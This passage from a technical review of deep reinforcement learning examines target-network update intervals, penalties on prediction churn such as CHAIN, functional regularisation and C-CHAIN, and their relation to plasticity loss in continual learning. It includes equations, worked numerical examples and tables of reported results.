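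No single value suits every task. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the best interval for DQN was 10 updates on Cartpole, and the roughly tuned choices for Acrobot and Pendulum were 50 and 500. A reasonable search starts from the algorithm's usual setting and tries values five times faster and five times slower, each with several seeds. Predictions on a reference set, logged just before each copy, then help to tell the possible faults apart:

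- *Values climb far above the returns the agent collects, and a longer interval stops the climb.* The targets were moving too fast.
- *Values climb by the same percentage per copy, whatever the interval.* The target network is only slowing a divergence, as with B = (1.2, 0). Better coverage of the data or a normalised critic is more likely to help.
- *Values swing up and down from copy to copy, further each time.* The critic is fitting each target too completely, as with B = (−1.2, 0). A shorter interval or Polyak averaging may stop it.
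- *The loss jumps at each copy, soon falls back and stays flat until the next, while returns improve slowly.* The critic has finished with its targets long before they change, and the interval is probably too long.
- *Values trail well behind steadily improving returns.* The targets may be out of date. If a faster rate doesn't close the gap, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in TD3's habit of taking the lower of two predictions.
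- *Many greedy actions change at every update, at any setting.* This is churn in the critic itself, and the target network isn't the tool for it.

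## Penalising changes in predictions directly

A churn penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the network's outputs for certain states change, so each update balances fitting the batch against keeping those outputs the same. Methods differ in which outputs they try to keep fixed and in how old a version of the network they use for comparison.

### Earlier methods

Durugkar and Stone (2017), in *TD Learning with Constrained Gradients*, protected a single prediction, the next-state value inside the bootstrapped target. They used a constraint instead of a penalty. Before each step, their method removes the part of the gradient that would change this value:

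$$g_{\text{cons}} = g - (g \cdot \hat g')\,\hat g'.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\hat g'$ is the gradient of the next state's value, scaled to length 1. In the A-to-B example with B = (0.8, 0.6), an ordinary update raises A's value by 0.1 and B's by 0.08. The constrained update raises A's value by 0.036 and leaves B's unchanged. If B's features are (1.2, 0), parallel to A's, the constraint removes the whole gradient, so the update never changes A's value.

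On Baird's counterexample, the constraint stopped the divergence, but two of the seven weights never moved, so the final values were wrong by the same amount in every state. This left the greedy policy correct. On a 10 × 10 grid world, the constrained critic had a mean squared error of 0.0076 without a target network, compared with 0.0335 for a DQN with one (ten runs each). It also learned Cartpole faster than DQN, with less variation between runs.

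The constraint did not carry over to a large Atari agent. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, tried it in place of their own penalty and could not get it to work. Their penalty, the temporal consistency loss, protects the same next-state value but allows it to move at a price:

$$L_{\text{TC}} = \sum_i p_i\, H\big(Q_\theta(s'_i,a'_i) - Q_{\theta^-}(s'_i,a'_i)\big),$$

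where $H$ is the Huber loss, $p_i$ is the transition's replay priority and $\theta^-$ is the latest target-network copy.

The agent needed this loss because it used a discount factor of 0.999. When there is no reward between two successive states, their correct values differ by 1% at a discount factor of 0.99, but by only 0.1% at 0.999. A network easily fails to distinguish such states, so an update to the first state's value also changes the second's. In a test on six Atari games, the agent without the loss learned faster at first, but its performance later collapsed, often with numerical errors. This is good evidence that this agent needed the loss, but it doesn't show that an agent with the usual discount factor would.

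Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, removed the target network from the target altogether. The current critic computes the bootstrapped target $y_\theta$, and a penalty with strength $\kappa$ discourages departures from an older copy $\bar\theta$:

$$L_{\text{FR}} = \frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B}\Big[\big(y_\theta - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2 + \kappa\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

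They had introduced this functional regularisation a year earlier, in *Beyond Target Networks* (2021). They argue that a target network already contains a hidden penalty. If the next state's value has risen by 1 since the last copy, freezing it lowers the TD error by $\gamma$. This slows learning when the values of the two states rise together, but pushes the current state's value the wrong way when one rises as the other falls. This is how frozen targets made the otherwise convergent example with B = (−1.2, 0) diverge.

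The explicit penalty compares the critic's prediction for each trained pair with the old copy's prediction for the same pair, so it always pulls the prediction back towards its earlier value. Its strength, $\kappa$, is set independently of the discount factor. In the example with B = (−1.2, 0) and $\kappa$ = 0.75, the error shrinks to about a quarter of its size between one refresh of the old copy and the next, if the critic has time to settle. With B = (1.2, 0), where TD learning diverges without the penalty, the error still grows by a third per refresh. This fits the proof by Piché and colleagues that if ordinary TD learning converges, the penalised version also converges for a small enough $\kappa$ and a long enough refresh interval.

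### How CHAIN works

These methods act on states in the training batch or on the states that follow them. Tang and Berseth designed CHAIN (Churn Approximated ReductIoN) to limit changes elsewhere. At every update, the agent draws a second random batch, $B_{\text{ref}}$, from its stored data and compares the current networks with the versions from one update earlier:

$$L_{\text{QC}}(\theta_t) = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(\bar s,\bar a)\in B_{\text{ref}}}\big(Q_{\theta_t}(\bar s,\bar a)-Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(\bar s,\bar a)\big)^2,$$

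$$L_{\text{PC}}(\phi_t) = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{\bar s\in B_{\text{ref}}} d\big(\pi_{\phi_t}(\bar s),\pi_{\phi_{t-1}}(\bar s)\big).$$

The distance $d$ is the squared difference for a deterministic actor and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for one that samples its actions. The critic then minimises its usual loss plus the value penalty, and the actor maximises its usual objective $J$ minus the policy penalty:

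$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta_t,B)+\lambda_Q L_{\text{QC}}(\theta_t), \qquad \max_\phi\; J(\phi_t,B)-\lambda_\pi L_{\text{PC}}(\phi_t).$$

An agent can use either penalty alone. The old weights are constants, so only the current weights receive a gradient.

Ideally, the penalty would apply to the change in predictions caused by the next update, from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. That change is unknown before the update, so Tang and Berseth penalise the change caused by the previous update instead. The substitute works well when successive updates move a prediction in the same direction. Adam makes this more likely because each of its steps includes gradients from earlier batches.

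Choosing the coefficients by hand is awkward because the size of the losses varies between tasks. CHAIN can instead set the value coefficient from running averages of the two losses:

$$\lambda_Q = \beta\,\frac{|\bar L_Q|}{|\bar L_{\text{QC}}|}.$$

With an average TD loss of 0.5, an average squared churn of 0.0005 and $\beta = 0.05$, the coefficient is 50 and the penalty adds 0.025 to the loss. The penalty can affect the weights more than the TD loss does, even though it is only 5% as large, because the gradient of a squared term depends on its unsquared size. A typical TD error here is 0.71, while a typical churn of 0.022 multiplied by the coefficient is 1.1. The rule also keeps the penalty from shrinking as churn declines, because halving the churn quadruples the coefficient.

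CHAIN doubles the number of samples per update and requires one extra copy of each penalised network. Tang and Berseth report similar running times with and without it on their GPUs. They don't compare it with an ordinary agent that uses the extra samples to double its batch size.

### One update and a thousand updates

Suppose the last update moved a reference value from 5.00 to 5.08. With a learning rate of 0.01, a coefficient of 5 and a kernel of 1 between the pair and itself, the penalty moves the value by

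$$-0.01 \times 2 \times 5 \times 0.08 \times 1 = -0.008,$$

which brings it back to 5.072. The training batch acts in the same step. If its effect is another rise of 0.08, the value ends at 5.152 instead of 5.16.

The penalty cancels a fraction $f = 2\,\alpha_{\text{lr}}\,\lambda\,k$ of the previous change, here a tenth. A coefficient of 50 would cancel all of it. A penalty that is too strong creates churn itself. With a coefficient of 100, it would subtract twice the previous change, sending the value to 4.92, and the next correction would be 0.32 in the other direction.

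For a critic that is linear in its weights, the penalty acts as negative momentum, since each step subtracts part of the previous one. If the training batches push a prediction up by 0.01 at every update, the penalty at each update is only $5 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0005$. Over 1,000 updates, the prediction drifts by 10 without the penalty and by 9.1 with it, because the penalty divides each step by $1+f$. In the runaway example with B = (1.2, 0), cancelling a tenth of each change lowers the growth of the error from 1.88% to 1.71% per update.

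Random pushes work no better in this linear calculation. The individual changes stay about the same size, and only their accumulated drift shrinks, by 9%. Tang and Berseth nevertheless measured a significant fall in churn in Double DQN. Larger fractions $f$ and changes in the kernel, which a linear model leaves out, probably both contribute to this fall.

*Gradient Descent Temporal Difference-difference Learning* (2022) uses a similar one-step comparison for value estimation. It modifies the GTD2 algorithm to keep each new value estimate close to the previous one, which requires almost no extra computation.

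A penalty tied to an older snapshot grows as the prediction moves away from that snapshot. With the same coefficient of 5 and upward push of 0.01, the penalty cancels the push once the prediction is 0.1 above the snapshot. If the agent takes a new snapshot every 100 updates, the prediction drifts by about 1.0 over 1,000 updates, compared with 9.1 under the one-step penalty.

But a penalty for moving away from a snapshot opposes needed learning as strongly as it opposes unwanted changes. If a trained pair's target is 6 above its snapshot value and the penalty has five times the weight of the TD loss, the critic stops after rising by 1, and it takes about four snapshots to cover half the distance. A one-step penalty falls to zero when the predictions stop changing, so it doesn't hold a critic short of its target this way.

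Piché and colleagues found both kinds of failure in an 11 × 11 version of Four Rooms, where they could calculate the true values, which all lie between 0 and 1. They tracked each critic's largest squared error, so an error above 1 meant that some prediction was outside this range.

When half the agent's actions were random, a penalty with $\kappa = 0.5$ was too weak if the old copy was refreshed every 10 updates. The median error was close to 1, with some outliers, and returns suffered. Refreshing the copy every 250 updates gave the best returns, and longer intervals were slightly worse. When 95% of actions were random, the best combination was $\kappa = 2.5$ and an interval of 500 updates, while a target network did not improve at any interval. Its errors stayed near 1, as they would for a critic that had hardly begun to learn.

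They also replaced the target network with the penalty in three Atari agents, on six games. They kept the old refresh interval and tuned only $\kappa$. DQN and Double DQN had ten seeds each, separate from those used for tuning:

- DQN improved on all six games. On Enduro, for example, the score rose from 463 ± 22 to 576 ± 22 (mean and standard error).
- Double DQN improved on four. Enduro rose from 693 ± 44 to 1,181 ± 28, but Seaquest went from 10,638 ± 454 to 7,124 ± 2,160. The two declines, on Seaquest and Beam Rider, are within two standard errors.
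- Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, gained clearly only on Beam Rider and lost on Breakout. Its mean on Space Invaders rose from 9,907 to 17,127, but with standard errors of about 3,100 on both figures.

The experiments measured only scores, so they give little information about churn. The smaller benefit for Rainbow suggests that other improvements to an agent can provide some of the same gains.

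### Results of penalising the critic

In Double DQN on MinAtar, Tang and Berseth used a value coefficient of 50 for Breakout and 100 for the other games. In Breakout, the penalty clearly reduced both value churn and the share of greedy actions that changed. Learning curves over six seeds were better across the games, most noticeably in Asterix and Seaquest. The automatic coefficient, with $\beta = 0.05$ throughout, matched or outperformed the manual ones.

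Two details of the setup limit what this result shows. The default learning rate was probably too high, as the test of slower learning suggested, so a fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for agents with and without the penalty. The agents also kept taking 10% of their actions at random after the initial period, ten times the usual share in Atari, so losing some of the exploration that churn provides would affect such agents little.

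TD3 and SAC benefited less. With value coefficients between 0.1 and 1, the penalty reduced value churn on the MuJoCo tasks but improved returns only slightly. Tang and Berseth again cite the target network as a reason, and add that the policy matters more because it interacts with the environment. Whatever the reason, the small improvement is evidence against value churn being a major obstacle for TD3 and SAC on these tasks, since reducing a major obstacle should have raised returns more.

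Offline tests allow a comparison of both penalties in numbers. IQL learned the AntMaze tasks, and AWAC, another offline actor-critic method, learned to turn a pen with a simulated hand. The penalised agents had twelve seeds, and the figures are means and standard errors:

| Task | No penalty | Critic penalty | Actor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, umaze | 77.0 ± 5.5 | 83.3 ± 2.7 | 84.4 ± 3.2 |
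| IQL, umaze-diverse | 54.3 ± 5.5 | 71.7 ± 7.2 | 62.5 ± 3.8 |
| IQL, medium-play | 65.8 ± 11.7 | 70.0 ± 3.3 | 72.5 ± 2.9 |
| IQL, medium-diverse | 73.8 ± 5.5 | 66.7 ± 3.8 | 76.7 ± 4.5 |
| IQL, large-play | 42.0 ± 4.5 | 43.3 ± 4.1 | 50.0 ± 4.6 |
| IQL, large-diverse | 30.3 ± 3.6 | 31.7 ± 2.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
| AWAC, pen-human | 81.1 ± 13.5 | 97.4 ± 3.5 | 99.7 ± 2.0 |
| AWAC, pen-cloned | 89.6 ± 15.6 | 96.7 ± 2.5 | 95.5 ± 2.3 |

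Most scores are higher with a penalty, but no single difference exceeds two standard errors. The largest difference relative to its standard error is the critic penalty's gain of 17.4 points on umaze-diverse, where the standard error is about 9. Averaged over the six mazes, the critic penalty added 3.9 points and the actor penalty 5.0, each with a standard error of about 3. The scores without a penalty again come from the public benchmark, which adds uncertainty that these standard errors don't include. The results are encouraging, but they could have arisen even if the penalties had no effect.

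### Results of penalising the actor

In TD3 and SAC, the actor penalty improved returns more often than the critic penalty did, especially on Ant. It helped TD3 more than SAC. Tang and Berseth suggest that the entropy bonus may make SAC's objective harder to combine with a penalty, and that SAC may benefit from the randomness that the penalty suppresses.

The gains from the two penalties did not add up when both were used. Tang and Berseth kept the coefficients they had used for each penalty alone, so the combined agent may have been too restrained. Some of the policy churn it lost may have been useful generalisation. They regard how to choose between the penalties, or combine them better, as an open problem.

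PPO received only the actor penalty, so its results are evidence about policy churn, not about the critic. PPO did better with the penalty on most of the robot-control tasks tested, which came from two collections and were run with twelve seeds each. In four MuJoCo tasks studied more closely, the penalty improved performance on Ant and HalfCheetah but made little difference on Hopper and Walker2d. Even without the penalty, policy churn declined during training because this version of PPO gradually lowers its learning rate.

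The largest gains came from bigger networks. PPO's default networks have two hidden layers of 256 units. Enlarging them increased policy churn and often harmed performance, although dividing the learning rate by the square root of the scale factor helped. With this adjustment, Tang and Berseth trained larger agents for ten million steps, with six seeds each:

| Task | Default size | 4× wider | 4× wider, penalty | 4× deeper | 4× deeper, penalty |
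|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 ± 256 | 3,014 ± 224 | 4,917 ± 109 | 2,778 ± 137 | 3,760 ± 158 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 ± 212 | 2,998 ± 238 | 4,831 ± 231 | 3,489 ± 166 | 4,091 ± 187 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 ± 269 | 3,795 ± 208 | 4,668 ± 234 | 2,846 ± 260 | 3,243 ± 174 |

In the wider networks, the gains on Ant and Humanoid are more than five standard errors. At eight times the default width, the penalty raised Humanoid's return from 3,198 ± 345 to 5,246 ± 131. On Walker2d, the gain is about 2.8 standard errors in the wider network and only 1.3 in the deeper one.

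This is the strongest evidence that a churn penalty can improve an agent. It does not show that the penalty helps large networks more than small ones, because these longer runs did not include a default-sized PPO with the penalty. Tang and Berseth also note that returns still rose proportionally less than network size, so the penalty did not solve the scaling problem.

The evidence for CHAIN comes mainly from experiments by the researchers who developed it. C-CHAIN, a later version, applies the idea to long training on changing tasks. Hussing and colleagues (2026) list CHAIN among the few existing methods for reducing variability in training but do not test it.

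Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED) lets the values change but makes the policy less sensitive to them. In each state, it samples several actions, measures how much the agent's two critics disagree about the actions' values, and raises the temperature where the disagreement is large. Across 18 control tasks, QED reduced the differences between policies from separate runs by up to a factor of 100 and kept returns competitive, though agents needed somewhat more data. Its effect on churn within a run has not yet been tested.

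### Setting the coefficient

A coefficient that works well for one agent can be useless for another. Tang and Berseth's value coefficients range from 0.01 for IQL to 100 for Double DQN. Their policy coefficient for PPO was 5,000 on Ant and 50 on the other MuJoCo tasks. The automatic rule narrows this range, but $\beta$ still varied from 0.1 for PPO on MuJoCo and 0.02 on the DeepMind Control tasks to 0.00005 for TD3's actor.

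Penalties tied to other networks have the same problem. Lee and colleagues used roughly tuned weights for the penalty in their gradient target tracking: 50 on Cartpole, 1 on Acrobot and 0.1 on Pendulum.

A practical search could go as follows:

1. Tune the learning rate and the target network without a penalty. Log returns, as well as churn on the reference set at lags of 1, 50 and 1,000 updates.
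2. Measure the average TD loss and the average squared churn, and choose a value coefficient that makes the penalty about 5% of the loss. For an actor, start from published coefficients for the same algorithm, because its objective has a different scale.
3. Try coefficients ten times smaller and ten times larger, then narrow the range.
4. In TD3 or SAC, begin with the actor penalty alone. If the critic penalty is also needed, lower both coefficients before combining them.
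5. Compare the best setting with the tuned baseline on at least ten new seeds.

The logs help to show in which direction to move a critic's coefficient:

| Measurement | Penalty too weak | Penalty too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Churn after one update | About the same as without the penalty | Almost zero, or reversing sign at every update |
| Drift over 1,000 updates | Values move far beyond the returns the agent collects | Values hardly leave their starting level |
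| TD loss | Surges as predictions run away | Stays high because the critic cannot follow its targets |
| Returns | Match the baseline, including its collapses | Rise smoothly but slowly |

A high TD loss or slowly improving returns can have causes other than an overly strong penalty, so a short run with the coefficient cut to a tenth is a useful check. If learning speeds up and the values remain reasonable, the penalty was too strong. If churn after one update has fallen but the values still drift steadily away from the returns, a larger coefficient on the one-step penalty is unlikely to help much, and a snapshot penalty is worth trying, with a refresh interval short enough for the critic to keep up with the policy.

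## Churn over long training on changing tasks

A network that has trained on several tasks in turn often learns the next one worse than a new network would, a problem called plasticity loss. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther et al., 2024) measures it by training the old network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task and comparing their final losses. Critics have this problem too. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN and Rainbow learned poorly in changing environments, and that only a tiny fraction of their units stayed active there.

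*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) argues that churn rises as plasticity falls, because both depend on the neural tangent kernel. Most of its evidence comes from policy networks.

### The error recursion

Let $E$ be the list of a network's errors on all inputs, each one the correct output minus the current output. To first order, one update changes the errors to

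$$E' = (I - \eta N S)E,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $N$ is the NTK matrix of gradient inner products, and $S$ is the sampling matrix, which is diagonal, with a 1 for each input in the training batch and a 0 for each of the others.

Suppose there are two inputs with gradients of length 1, whose inner product is 0.99, so they are almost parallel:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

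If the errors are 1 and −1 and $\eta = 0.1$, an update on the first input alone reduces the first error to 0.9 but moves the second further from zero, to −1.099, which is almost as large a change. If the gradients were perpendicular, the second error would stay at −1.

Training on both inputs at once doesn't remove the difficulty. The table gives the number of updates needed to halve the errors when both inputs are in every batch:

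| Inner product of the gradients | Approximate rank of $N$ | Both errors equal | Errors equal in size, opposite in sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4 | 693 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | never |

(The approximate rank is the number of singular values needed to make up 99% of their total, which is the measure Tang and colleagues use.)

When the gradients of two network outputs are nearly parallel, training can quickly raise or lower both outputs together but can hardly move them apart. If the next task requires them to differ, the network will seem to have lost its ability to learn.

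Churn also depends on the size of the gradients. Tripling every gradient multiplies $N$ by nine but leaves the rank unchanged. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, it also multiplies churn by nine. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) argues that plasticity depends on how uneven the kernel's eigenvalues are, not on their scale, because a larger scale just requires a lower learning rate. Churn can therefore rise without any loss of plasticity.

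The recursion is a simplified model of both networks in an agent. It assumes that training moves outputs towards their correct values. But a critic trains towards bootstrapped targets, which may be wrong, and PPO's policy has no correct outputs to train towards.

### A cycle between rank and churn

Tang and colleagues propose that falling rank and rising churn reinforce each other. A new network's gradients differ across inputs. A simple function can fit the limited data from its first task, and gradient descent tends to find such a function. The gradients at different inputs therefore become more alike, so the rank of $N$ falls and churn increases. When the task changes, the network starts from outputs that earlier churn has altered, and its gradients are more correlated than they were initially. Training on the new task then lowers the rank further.

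The recursion implies that more overlap between gradients means more churn if the gradients stay the same size. The step in the cycle from churn back to lower rank is a verbal argument, because the recursion describes how errors change for a given $N$ but not how $N$ itself changes.

### The two effects of C-CHAIN

C-CHAIN, short for Continual Churn Approximated Reduction, applies the CHAIN penalty throughout a sequence of tasks. Tang and colleagues derive two effects from the gradient of the penalty. With one trained pair, one reference pair and a kernel of $k$ between them, the churn is $\eta k\delta$, where $\delta$ is the TD error. The gradient of half its square is

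$$\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta k \delta)^2 = \eta^2\big(k\delta^2\,\nabla_\theta k - k^2\delta\, g\big),$$

where $g$ is the critic's gradient at the trained pair and the target is constant.

The first term pushes the kernel towards zero, which makes the two gradients less correlated. The second changes the size of the ordinary training step. With a single trained pair it always enlarges the step, because reducing the TD error also reduces the churn. (The published formula has the opposite sign, because it takes the derivative of the squared error to be the target minus the prediction.)

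In a larger batch, the second term can improve one pair's value estimate while worsening another's. Suppose two trained pairs have TD errors of 1 and −0.5 and the same positive kernel with the reference pair. Together, their updates raise the reference pair's value. The penalty can reduce this change by raising both trained values, but that moves the second pair's value away from its target.

This derivation may not describe the algorithm exactly. It differentiates the churn that the next update will cause, but CHAIN's practical loss uses the churn from the previous update and treats the old weights as constants. If C-CHAIN does the same, its gradient contains no derivative of $k$, and any decorrelation must be indirect.

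Tang and colleagues tested the two effects in Starpilot and Chaser, two ProcGen games. They split the penalty's gradient into a part parallel to PPO's gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Each part alone improved on ordinary PPO, the perpendicular part by more, and using both worked best. Tang and colleagues take the perpendicular part to represent decorrelation, but it contains everything in the penalty's gradient that isn't parallel to PPO's.

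### Results on 24 task sequences

The experiments cover 24 sequences, and in 23 of them the penalty applied only to the policy network:

| Sequences | Agent | Network penalised | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from Gym Control (sum) | PPO | policy | −1,157 | −221 |
| 16 from ProcGen (sum) | PPO | policy | 55.0 | 101.8 |
| Walker | PPO | policy | 305 ± 19 | 473 ± 18 |
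| Quadruped | PPO | policy | 250 ± 26 | 315 ± 44 |
| Dog | PPO | policy | 130 ± 6 | 174 ± 9 |
| MinAtar | Double DQN | critic | 22.0 ± 0.7 | 29.5 ± 0.7 |

Scores are average returns over the whole sequence, with standard errors where available. The Gym Control and ProcGen agents had six seeds per sequence, and the others had twelve.

In Gym Control, each new task adds a different fixed offset to the observations. C-CHAIN came first only on MountainCar. On CartPole it scored 160, behind TRAC (217) and L2 Init (266). TRAC is an optimiser that pulls the weights back towards their starting point, and L2 Init penalises distance from the initial weights. C-CHAIN narrowly led L2 Init in the total, −221 to −244, because it was 124 points ahead on MountainCar.

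The ProcGen results are stronger. Each sequence consists of five levels of one game, with two million steps per level. C-CHAIN had the highest mean in 14 of the 16 games, all but Ninja and Leaper, and its total of 101.8 was well above TRAC's 77.3. Its lead was clear in some games, such as Miner, where it scored 9.9 and the runner-up 6.2. In others, including Fruitbot and Climber, the lead was well within the standard errors.

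In all 16 games, C-CHAIN also beat a PPO agent that restarted with a new network at every level. Tang and colleagues attribute this to plasticity loss within each level, which restarting between levels can't prevent. But restarting also discards useful skills, an explanation they give for the robot tasks, where learning to stand can help with learning to walk.

On the Quadruped sequence, ordinary PPO scored slightly higher than the restarted agent, so this comparison shows no plasticity loss. C-CHAIN's gain on that sequence is only about 1.2 standard errors, although the paper describes all three robot results as significant.

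Only the MinAtar experiment tested a critic. Double DQN played Space Invaders, Asterix and Seaquest for 1.5 million steps each, and the penalty raised its score by 34%, more than seven standard errors. This is good evidence that penalising a critic's churn can help over a sequence of games. It's much weaker evidence about plasticity, because Tang and Berseth had already found that the penalty helped Double DQN on single MinAtar games. The later experiment had no restarted agent for comparison, and it didn't measure the critic's NTK.

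### Which causes which?

Tang and colleagues measured the kernel only for the policy and only in one game, Starpilot, and they did not plot churn itself. Under ordinary PPO, the kernel's approximate rank fluctuated and fell overall, while its off-diagonal entries grew sharply. With C-CHAIN, the rank stayed high and the off-diagonal entries stayed small.

The matrix they measured also differs from the $N$ in the recursion. They divided the data from each round of play into 100 mini-batches, computed the gradient of PPO's objective on each, and took the inner products of those gradients. These gradients depend on both how well the recorded actions turned out and how the network's outputs respond to its weights, so a change in the matrix could come from either.

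Adding the churn penalty raised both the rank and the score, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the penalty also restrained the policy and kept the diagonal entries of the matrix small, so the better score might come from smaller steps. TRAC, which has no churn penalty, was between PPO and C-CHAIN in both rank and score in Starpilot (the scores were 8.0 for PPO, 18.1 for TRAC and 19.7 for C-CHAIN). Low rank could cause both the churn and the poor learning, or all three could follow from something else, such as weights that have moved too far from their starting point.

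Results from supervised learning are evidence against churn as a general cause of plasticity loss. On a sequence of MNIST tasks with random labels, C-CHAIN raised average accuracy from 15% to 25%, while L2 Init reached 86%. Tang and colleagues suggest that churn does more damage in reinforcement learning because of the chain effect. That could be true, but the MNIST experiment can't test it, and it hasn't been proven that the chain effect amplifies churn.

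*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found similar, nearly low-rank patterns in the kernels of three networks that had lost plasticity after quite different training. This makes the kernel useful for diagnosis, but it is also consistent with low rank being a common result of several kinds of damage.

High rank doesn't guarantee learning either. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network whose kernel has nearly full rank but which learns nothing from a new task. With 100 inputs, for example, the kernel can have rank 98 while the new task's errors lie entirely in one of the two directions that the kernel maps to zero. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged at any learning rate.

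A cleaner experiment would change rank and churn separately. One group of agents could be trained with a penalty on the kernel's unevenness, with learning rates adjusted so that churn matched the baseline. Another could have less churn than the baseline but the same rank. If only the first group learned new tasks better, rank would be the more likely cause.

### Rival explanations and fixes

Several methods from 2026 target the kernel, the weights or the data, and report little about churn itself.

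InterpLayers come closest to the account of Tang and colleagues. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* replaces ordinary layers with InterpLayers, which mix a fixed path and a learned path in proportions that depend on the input. The paper proves an upper limit on churn and shows that the mixing keeps adding to the rank of the NTK. In experiments, InterpLayers performed about as well as the best existing methods and could be combined with them. But an upper limit doesn't mean that typical churn is low, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the limit from that of rank.

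*SPHERE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets the kernel's rank in mixture-of-experts policies, which send each input to a few of several smaller networks. It penalises uneven features in the last hidden expert layer of the actor. On a sequence of five humanoid-robot tasks, this penalty raised the average success rate from 0.36 to 0.54 and kept the kernel's rank higher than in the unpenalised policies. It also outperformed C-CHAIN applied to the same kind of actor. Penalising every hidden layer worked less well (0.42), perhaps because it restricted what the earlier layers could learn. SPHERE penalises only the actor, so these results are not direct evidence about critics.

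The best causal evidence comes from a simpler setting. In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) initialized networks with the same overall weight size but different numbers of large singular values in their weight matrices. The fewer large singular values a network had, the longer it took to fit a set of MNIST images. Because the experimenters set the unevenness themselves, this shows that uneven weights can slow learning. They propose clipping every singular value to a range such as 1/4 to 4 at regular intervals. They tracked how uneven the weights were but did not measure churn.

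*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies critics directly. It shares an author, Hongyao Tang, with C-CHAIN. The paper notes that theory guarantees a full-rank kernel for a wide network with random weights, but not for a critic that continues training from its previous solution. The critic's kernel can therefore lose rank, though it won't necessarily do so.

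The other proposed explanation is that new data lose influence as the replay buffer grows. When added, the tenth episode makes up 10% of the buffer and the thousandth makes up 0.1%. If the critic has already fitted the older data, the gradient from new experience shrinks in the same proportion. This result is cleanest for the last step of an episode, where there is no bootstrapped target to change. Each new episode's share also stops falling once a fixed-size buffer is full.

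Smaller gradients produce less churn, so a critic whose gradients shrink could learn more slowly while its predictions become steadier. Wu and colleagues' remedy, Sample Weight Decay, samples recent transitions more often by reducing each transition's weight linearly with age, down to a minimum. The method improved TD3, Double DQN and SAC. They tracked plasticity with a measure based on the gradients reaching each neuron, which doesn't show whether churn rose or fell.

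These explanations can all be partly right. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the strongest results usually come from combining weight regularisation with resets or changes to the architecture, which suggests more than one cause. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that several remedies from other settings failed in on-policy agents, and some did worse than no remedy.

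### When old values need to change

A change in rewards can make a critic's old predictions wrong, and a penalty for changing those predictions then helps preserve the errors. How much the penalty interferes with correcting them depends on which states it covers.

C-CHAIN with PPO takes both its training and reference batches from the latest round of play. It doesn't preserve predictions from earlier tasks, so it can adapt, but it does nothing specific to prevent forgetting. Double DQN takes its batches from a replay buffer. In the MinAtar sequence, the buffer holds 500,000 transitions, so 50,000 steps after the game changes, 90% of the samples still come from the previous game.

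Old transitions left in the replay buffer after a change of game do little harm if the two games look different, but they matter more if the agent meets the same states with new rewards. Suppose an action used to end the episode with a reward of 1 and now ends it with 0. If 90% of the stored examples of that action are old, the critic's best fit is 0.9. A churn penalty slows the critic's movement even towards 0.9, and removing the penalty wouldn't correct the data. Sampling recent transitions more often would help, but the critic might forget the old task sooner.

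Decorrelating gradients can also slow learning when many values need to change in the same direction. In the two-input example, halving a shared error takes four updates with nearly parallel gradients and seven with perpendicular ones. If a new reward lowers the value of a whole region, a critic that generalises widely can adjust after the agent visits a few states, but one that behaves like a table needs the agent to visit them all. Something similar may explain C-CHAIN's slow start on MountainCar. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn also slowed the spread of useful exploratory behaviour. The C-CHAIN agent then improved steadily, while ordinary PPO learned faster but collapsed.

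Learning new tasks and remembering old ones need separate tests. Tang and colleagues score agents only on the current task, so forgetting does not affect their results. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) measured both by taking an agent's return at the end of training on each task and subtracting the return it later lost on that task. The study compared PPO and three modified versions of it, including C-CHAIN, with evolutionary methods, which change weights by random mutation and selection. The modified versions regained some of PPO's lost plasticity but forgot more than PPO did. An evolutionary method scored significantly better than all the reinforcement-learning agents in 8 of 18 settings, and no reinforcement-learning agent significantly beat all the evolutionary methods in any setting.

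### How to tell the failures apart

Slow learning after a task change can come from lost plasticity, an overly strong penalty or old data. A short side experiment can help tell these causes apart. The experimenter collects a few thousand transitions from the new task, computes their bootstrapped targets once, and keeps those targets fixed. The experimenter then trains three critics on them for the same number of updates: a copy of the current critic with the penalty, a copy without it, and a new network. The final step is to compare their losses on held-out transitions.

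- *Both copies learn much less than the new network.* The critic has probably lost plasticity, and weakening the penalty won't restore it. Repeating the test with Adam's running averages cleared shows whether out-of-date optimiser statistics are part of the problem.
- *Only the penalised copy falls behind.* The penalty is too strong for the new task.
- *Both copies keep up, but the agent still learns slowly.* The network can learn, so the likelier causes are old transitions in the buffer, poor exploration or bad targets.
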